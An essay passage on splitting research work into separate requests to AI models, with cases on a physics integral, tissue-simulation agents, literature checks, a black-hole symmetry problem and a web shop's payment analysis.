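A research problem is easiest to give to a model when somebody can check the answer without knowing how the model reached it. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, had spent about six months on an integral and solved only one case. In the GPT-5 collection, he describes giving a related case to GPT-5 Pro, which solved it in 40 minutes by a method he hadn't found. He could trust the answer more because it had the form he expected from his earlier numerical results. The problem was also short to specify, although he had to state which angle was which because physicists and mathematicians use opposite conventions.

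Coding also splits well into short calls, as long as somebody runs the code and reports the result. In *Morpheus.AI* (Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), agents built simulations of living tissue from 15 published studies. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents that could run their simulations scored 0.83 to 0.86 out of 1, while those that could only write them scored 0.55. With the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the two groups scored 0.60 to 0.73 and 0.11, respectively. A person making separate calls could run each simulation herself and return the output, but she would have to be present every time. The agents in *Morpheus.AI* did far better than those in the NeurIPS experiment, probably in part because each study had already established what the simulation should reproduce.

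Literature checks can be separate requests, but somebody has to think of making them. One team in the GPT-5 collection solved a problem about error-correcting codes with the model's help, then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the answer nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's part of the proof was the same as his. When the team asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. References still need checking, since GPT-5 Pro also gave Gowers one that didn't exist.

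The decision to reject a plausible answer is harder to delegate. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly reported that there were none of interest. In a new conversation, he first gave it a simpler version without the black hole. It solved that, and then the original. The easier problem may have helped, or the second attempt may have been luckier. Lupsasca knew to try again because he had already found the symmetries himself, and a researcher who hadn't might have accepted the first answer.

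Choosing the question is the hardest part to separate, because the choice affects every later piece. The work becomes nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, only after somebody has settled the question and what would count as an answer. But even a correct result may not matter. Suppose the web shop's analyst fixes the dates and shows that customers now pay two days sooner. If one wholesaler owes nearly all the money and has always paid on the last day of the month, the reminders have made almost no difference to the shop's cash. The analyst would not learn this from her requests about loading, plotting and comparing payments unless she also thought to ask who owed the money.
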